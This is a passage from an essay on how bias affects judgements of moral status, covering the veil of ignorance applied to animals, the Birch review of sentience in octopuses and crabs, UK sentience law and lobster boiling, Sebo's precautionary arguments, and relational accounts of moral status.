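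Other studies suggest that dehumanization matters for some kinds of violence. In 2017 Tage Rai and colleagues reported that participants were more willing to harm people described in dehumanizing terms if they would gain by it, but not if they thought the victims deserved it. This makes sense, because someone who wants money may find it convenient to think that his victim can't feel much, whereas someone who wants revenge needs a victim who can understand and suffer. In 2022 Alexander Landry and colleagues reported that Nazi propagandists became less likely to attribute basic human experiences to Jews in the years before the Holocaust, and attributed more agency to Jews after the killing began. Perhaps the propagandists were first discouraging sympathy and then encouraging fear.

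If that distinction is right, Lévi-Strauss's cycle explains exploitation better than it explains hatred. People who want others' land or labour, as conquerors and slaveholders did, may find it useful to have a class of beings that anyone may use. Treating animals better could make that class somewhat less useful, but it would do much less to protect people whose persecutors envy them or blame them for a crime.

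Kateb's appeal to human greatness has the same limitation. A torturer who believes that his prisoner planted a bomb already knows that the prisoner is human, and learning that humans rank above horses gives him no reason to stop. The prisoner needs a rule against torturing anyone, whatever they have done, and a court willing to enforce it. The rule can be as simple and firm as Smith wants, and it can apply to every human being while leaving open what people may do to a horse.

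## Procedures for limiting the bias of human judges

A court can protect a prisoner from his torturer because the torturer does not decide the case. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that people who judge their own cases favour themselves and their friends. He thought the need for an impartial judge was one of the main reasons to have a government. He added that an absolute king does not meet this need, because the king still judges his own case.

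James Madison, in *The Federalist 10* (1787), applied the rule that no one should judge their own case to legislatures, where it is much harder to follow. A law on private debts is in effect a judgement between creditors and debtors, but the legislators who vote on it are creditors and debtors themselves. Madison concluded that people cannot remove the causes of this bias and can only control its effects. His remedy was a large republic with so many competing interests that none could easily win a majority.

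This works less well for animals. Fishermen, pig farmers and drug companies have different interests, but animals cannot vote, and most voters benefit in some way from using them. Still, few people have much at stake in any one practice. Someone who eats lobster once a year can judge how cooks kill lobsters almost as an outsider.

Setting the criteria in advance helps a little, but the people who set them already know they are human. Some philosophers have therefore asked what we would choose if we didn't know we were human.

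### Choosing without knowing one's species

Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their class, wealth and talents from them. A woman who doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor has no reason to favour the rich. Rawls assumed that everyone behind the veil would turn out to be a person. In 1979 the American philosopher Donald VanDeVeer proposed that the veil should hide their species too, and the Welsh philosopher Mark Rowlands developed the idea in the 1990s.

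Suppose an island has 1,000 people and 3,000 hens. The islanders can keep the hens in cages or in barns with perches and nests, which would add £20 a year to each person's spending on eggs. Islanders who think only of themselves will choose cages. But someone behind the veil of ignorance who has an equal chance of being any of the 4,000 has three chances in four of being a hen. She would surely risk having to pay £20 a year to avoid a life in a cage. Rawls thought people behind the veil should not rely on such odds, but should guard against the worst position they might end up in. The worst position here is a caged hen's, so she would choose barns by his method too.

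Whether she should favour giving up eggs altogether is less clear, because the islanders would then stop breeding hens. If the veil guarantees that she will exist, she will be one of the people and lose only the eggs she would have eaten. If it doesn't, she has to compare a hen's life with no life at all, and self-interest is a poor guide to that.

A more basic objection is that somebody has to decide who stands behind the veil. If we include the island's ten million ants, the chooser is more than 99.9 per cent likely to be an ant, so the price of eggs will hardly matter to the choice. If we leave the ants out, their interests count for nothing. The British philosopher Peter Carruthers objected in 1992 that hiding the choosers' species assumes that animals have moral standing, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

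Rowlands answers that Rawls's veil of ignorance hides people's talents because nobody earns them, and that it should also hide whether they are human or rational, since nobody earns that either. Hiding sentience for the same reason would let in stones, but this would change nothing, because nothing can go well or badly for a stone and a chooser can safely ignore the possibility of becoming one. This is a good defence of including any being that has something to lose, but it doesn't establish which beings those are. People who disagree about ants or plants will still disagree behind the veil.

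The veil of ignorance works best for exposing rules that only the winners would accept, and there is some evidence that it affects people's choices. In experiments that Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman published in 2019, participants who first imagined having an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision were more willing to choose what helped the most people. But the decisions affected only humans. A meat-eater who imagines being a hen has to guess at the hen's feelings, and Bastian's experiments suggest that he will underestimate them.

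### Giving animals the benefit of the doubt

In 2021 the British government had to decide whether a new law on animal sentience should cover crabs, lobsters and octopuses. It didn't ask the lobster trade. Its environment department, Defra, commissioned a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 scientific studies. Cephalopods include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and decapods include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The team looked for eight things:

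1. Receptors that detect harmful stimuli, such as extreme heat
2. Brain regions that combine information from different senses
3. Nerve pathways connecting the receptors to those regions
4. Responses to harm that change under painkillers or anaesthetics, or under similar chemicals that the animal makes itself
5. Trade-offs between avoiding harm and gaining a reward
6. Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound
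7. Learning to associate harm with something neutral, or learning new ways to avoid it
8. Seeking out painkillers or anaesthetics when injured

Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel's 2009 study of hermit crabs illustrates the fifth criterion. They gave the crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, and the crabs were more likely to leave if they were in a kind of shell they liked less. A simple reflex wouldn't depend on the quality of the shell.

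None of the eight criteria proves sentience by itself. The team rated its confidence that each group of animals met each criterion, and counted a criterion as met only when that confidence was high or very high. Meeting three criteria counted as "substantial" evidence, five as "strong" and seven as "very strong". Octopuses met seven, true crabs five, and lobsters and crayfish three. In a later update, Schnell and colleagues credited squid and cuttlefish with four and nautiluses with one.

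The team had revised a list of criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics drew up in 1991. Their reasons for the changes didn't depend on which animals met the criteria. For example, the old list treated any humanlike response to injury as evidence of pain. But people pull their hands off a hot stove before they feel pain, so this response isn't evidence of pain even in humans.

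Birch and colleagues recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, including those that met few of the criteria. Penaeid shrimps, a family that includes many farmed prawns, met only the first criterion, which an animal that felt nothing could easily meet. The team pointed out that hardly anyone had studied these shrimps, and that they were not confident that any animal *failed* a criterion. They also noted that the law already protects all vertebrates by generalising from a few well-studied species, such as rats. This is a reasonable way to treat unstudied animals with well-studied relatives, but it means that the case for protecting these shrimps rests mostly on evidence from crabs.

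The team also rejected the demand for certainty. Britain brought the common octopus under its law on animal experiments in 1993, after official advisers said that the evidence was inconclusive and that the octopus should have the benefit of the doubt. Doctors, by contrast, had demanded proof that newborn babies felt pain before treating it.

Birch developed this approach in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient and we know enough about it to design precautions. He then asks whether a particular precaution is proportionate to the risk. He also applies the framework to AI, where he describes a "gaming problem". Language models learn from text in which humans describe their feelings, so they can imitate the signs of sentience whether or not they feel anything. He wants regulation to be developed ahead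 of the technology.

Precaution mainly limits people's tendency to settle doubts in their own favour, but someone still has to choose which beings to investigate. Defra chose cephalopods and decapods, so the team it commissioned didn't assess insects.

### What changed for lobsters

In November 2021 ministers added the animals to their bill and assured the shellfish and restaurant trades that this would not directly affect them. The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* requires the Secretary of State to appoint an Animal Sentience Committee, but it doesn't prohibit any treatment of animals. The committee may report on whether the government has properly considered how a policy could harm animals, and the minister must respond in Parliament within three months, not counting long breaks. The committee published its views on a law about glue traps in March 2026, and the UK government's *Government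 response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2026) followed in September.

Having to give reasons in public limits an interested judge's bias, but only weakly. Under the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, the minister appoints the committee's members and can reject their advice, and their recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. Jowitt (2022) points out in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* that the Act's title is misleading, because the Act covers a list of animals, not every sentient one. Ministers can add invertebrates to the list if both Houses of Parliament agree, but the Act gives them no power to remove any. To exclude an inconvenient animal, as Congress excluded laboratory mice, a minister would need a new Act.

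Other British laws still use older lists. The Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (January 2026) called the differences scientifically unjustifiable. A researcher needs a licence to perform a painful experiment on an octopus but not on a crab, and the main law against cruelty covers neither. The committee expected people's economic interests to affect any change. In February it told a group of MPs that the document was an opinion and not a formal report, so the government didn't have to respond.

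The clearest test is boiling lobsters alive, which the 2021 review recommended banning wherever a more humane method was available. In England, regulations from 2015 already prohibited causing animals avoidable pain when killing them. If lobsters feel pain and cooks can kill them faster, boiling them alive would seem to be illegal under those regulations. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) reports that a foundation put this argument to Defra and threatened to sue. In its *Animal welfare strategy for England*, published in December 2025, the UK government promised guidance stating that live boiling is not acceptable. A month later, the Shellfish Association of Great Britain (SAGB, 2026), a trade body, noted that nobody had yet received any.

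UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) describes how campaigners then put the same case to the Welsh government. Neve's *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive* reports that the government agreed that live boiling was unacceptable, although shellfish make up 90 per cent of the catch landed in Wales. But Hedges complained in *The Welsh Government says boiling lobsters alive is wrong* that cooks were still dropping conscious lobsters into boiling water while officials worked on guidance.

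Insects may wait longer to be added. On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals wrote to Defra's ministers asking for a clear procedure for deciding when new evidence should trigger a review. Veit (2026), who signed the letter, explains in *Breaking News* that ministers have the power to add animals but no standing process for deciding when to use it.

### Small chances and large numbers

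The American philosopher Jeff Sebo asks for less evidence than Birch does. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), he argues that if a being has a non-negligible chance of mattering morally, we should give it some consideration when our actions affect it. We already think this way about drunk driving. A drunk driver will probably get home without hurting anyone, but the small chance that he will kill someone is reason enough not to drive.

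Consider a farm that kills a billion black soldier fly larvae a year for animal feed. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that larvae can suffer, and that if they can, a slow death is a thousandth as bad for a larva as for a hen. All these figures are invented, but they show how the reasoning works:

1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10,000

Killing the larvae instantly would then be worth as much, on average, as sparing 10,000 hens a slow death. If the change cost £5,000 a year, that would be 50p per hen, which seems cheap. But if the chance that larvae can suffer is only one in 100,000, the change is worth as much as sparing ten hens, at £500 each. Nobody knows which estimate of that chance is closer to the truth.

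Critics worry that tiny chances multiplied by vast numbers will outweigh everything else. There are roughly 10³⁰ bacteria on earth. If each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of mattering, and would then matter a billionth as much as a person, together they would still count as much as a billion people.

Sebo includes the word "non-negligible" to prevent this, since it lets us ignore chances below some threshold. In a 2023 paper on AI, he and Robert Long used a threshold of one in a thousand, and argued that some AI systems would pass it by 2030. Bacteria would fall far below it. But any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and interested judges, such as a fly farmer estimating the chance that larvae can suffer, would be tempted to settle on a figure just below it.

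The threshold doesn't help with beings just above it either, if there are enough of them. There may be ten quintillion insects alive at any time, so even if there is only a modest chance that they matter, their combined interests could outweigh those of all humans. Sebo partly accepts this, and thinks humans may not always deserve priority. But he also thinks we have special duties to one another, know much better how to help people than insects, and can't help anyone if we neglect ourselves.

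Multiplying the chance that larvae can suffer by the number of larvae also ignores whether the chances are independent. If a safety measure gives each of a million people an independent 1 per cent chance of being saved, it will almost certainly save about 10,000 of them. The larvae's chances aren't independent, because they are all the same kind of creature. Either nearly all of them can suffer or nearly none can, so there is a 99 per cent chance that the farmer's £5,000 helps nobody. Someone could reasonably spend less on that gamble than on a sure thing with the same average benefit, so the average benefit needn't determine how much consideration larvae get. But it would be hard to justify spending nothing when the gamble is cheap and might spare a billion animals.

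### Advocates and citizens' panels

Courts often appoint someone to speak for a child, and the same can be done for animals. From 1992 the Swiss canton of Zurich had an official advocate who represented animals in cruelty cases. Its best-known advocate, Antoine Goetschel, unsuccessfully represented a dead pike that an angler had taken about ten minutes to land. In 2010 Swiss voters rejected, by about 70 per cent to 30, a proposal to give every canton an animal advocate, and Zurich then abolished its own post.

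An advocate for animals makes sure that someone argues the animal's side, which matters when everyone else involved has a reason to leave it out. But people still decide the case, and they can also abolish the advocate's position. The advocate may also be wrong about what an animal wants, and the animal can't dismiss him. His job gives him an interest in finding victims, though such an interest matters less in someone who argues one side than in a judge, as long as others can answer him.

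Birch proposes that experts decide which beings are sentience candidates and that randomly chosen citizens decide which precautions are proportionate. Random selection makes it hard for an industry to fill the panel with its supporters, but it doesn't remove an interest that nearly everyone shares. If one person in ten avoids meat, a representative panel of 50 will have about 45 members who eat it.

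Citizens drawn by lot will sometimes vote against their own convenience. In 2024 a German citizens' assembly on food, with 160 members chosen this way, recommended that consumers pay a levy to improve conditions for farm animals. In a British YouGov poll cited by Restaurant Online, almost 80 per cent of people thought it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if the animals feel pain. However, poll respondents give up nothing by answering, and few of them often cook lobster. Panels will probably judge practices that benefit a small trade more fairly than those that supply food most people eat.

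### Status through relationships

All these procedures try to find out which beings have a property that matters, such as sentience. The American philosopher David Gunkel and the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh think this is the wrong place to start. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) summarises their work, reporting that Gunkel argues the search for properties fails and Coeckelbergh holds that moral status grows through social practices. For example, a family that names a pig and lets it sleep by the stove comes to see it as someone who matters by living with it, without first testing it for sentience.

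Nobody can check another being's feelings directly, so a judge who wants to exclude an animal can always ask for more proof. The relational approach removes this excuse because it doesn't make moral status depend on such proof. It also describes quite well how people often come to care about strangers, as Rorty thought.

Humans largely decide which relationships animals have with them. A farmer may keep one pig by the stove and a thousand others in a shed that visitors never see. If moral status depends on relationships, he has decided the pigs' status too. Slaveholders' established social practices likewise gave the people they enslaved a very low place. Gunkel could reply that another being can make a claim on us before we have decided anything about it, and Coeckelbergh could reply that people can criticise and change their practices. But to criticise how the pigs in the shed are treated,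 we would naturally point out that they are just like the pig by the stove, which is an appeal to their properties.

Both philosophers developed their views largely by thinking about robots. Pasandi and Pasandi apply a similar approach to chatbots that people treat as companions, and propose degrees of moral consideration without claiming that any current system is conscious. The problem of power is worse with these chatbots, because a company can design them to be lovable. Customers' attachment to a chatbot may give the company duties to those customers, but it is weak evidence that anyone has duties to the chatbot.

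### Including too many or too few

Protecting beings that don't matter wastes money and effort, and may harm people. A rule that protected flies as strictly as children could make food more expensive for poor families, and a ban on experiments with mice might have delayed penicillin. The burden can also fall on one group. Full protection for early embryos, for example, would restrict pregnant women far more than any rule about lobsters would restrict diners. But excluding beings that do matter can mean letting billions of them suffer.

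Whether it is worse to protect too many beings or too few depends on the protection, and protecting too many does the least harm when the protection demands little of people. Hedges writes that a boiled lobster can take more than two minutes to die, whereas a trained person can split one lengthwise in under ten seconds. If lobsters turn out to feel nothing, cooks will have wasted a little time learning the method. A right never to be killed would put lobster fishermen out of work, so it needs much better evidence.

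The two mistakes also differ in how likely anyone is to correct them. If a government protects lobsters for no good reason, fishermen and restaurant owners will complain, hire lawyers and pay for new research. If it wrongly leaves lobsters unprotected, the lobsters can't do any of this, and the people who benefit have no reason to object. This favours giving doubtful cases some cheap protection first and relaxing it if later evidence doesn't support it. But not everyone harmed by protection can complain. A patient who will need a drug in twenty years doesn't know that a rule made today has delayed it, so she needs someone to represent her too.
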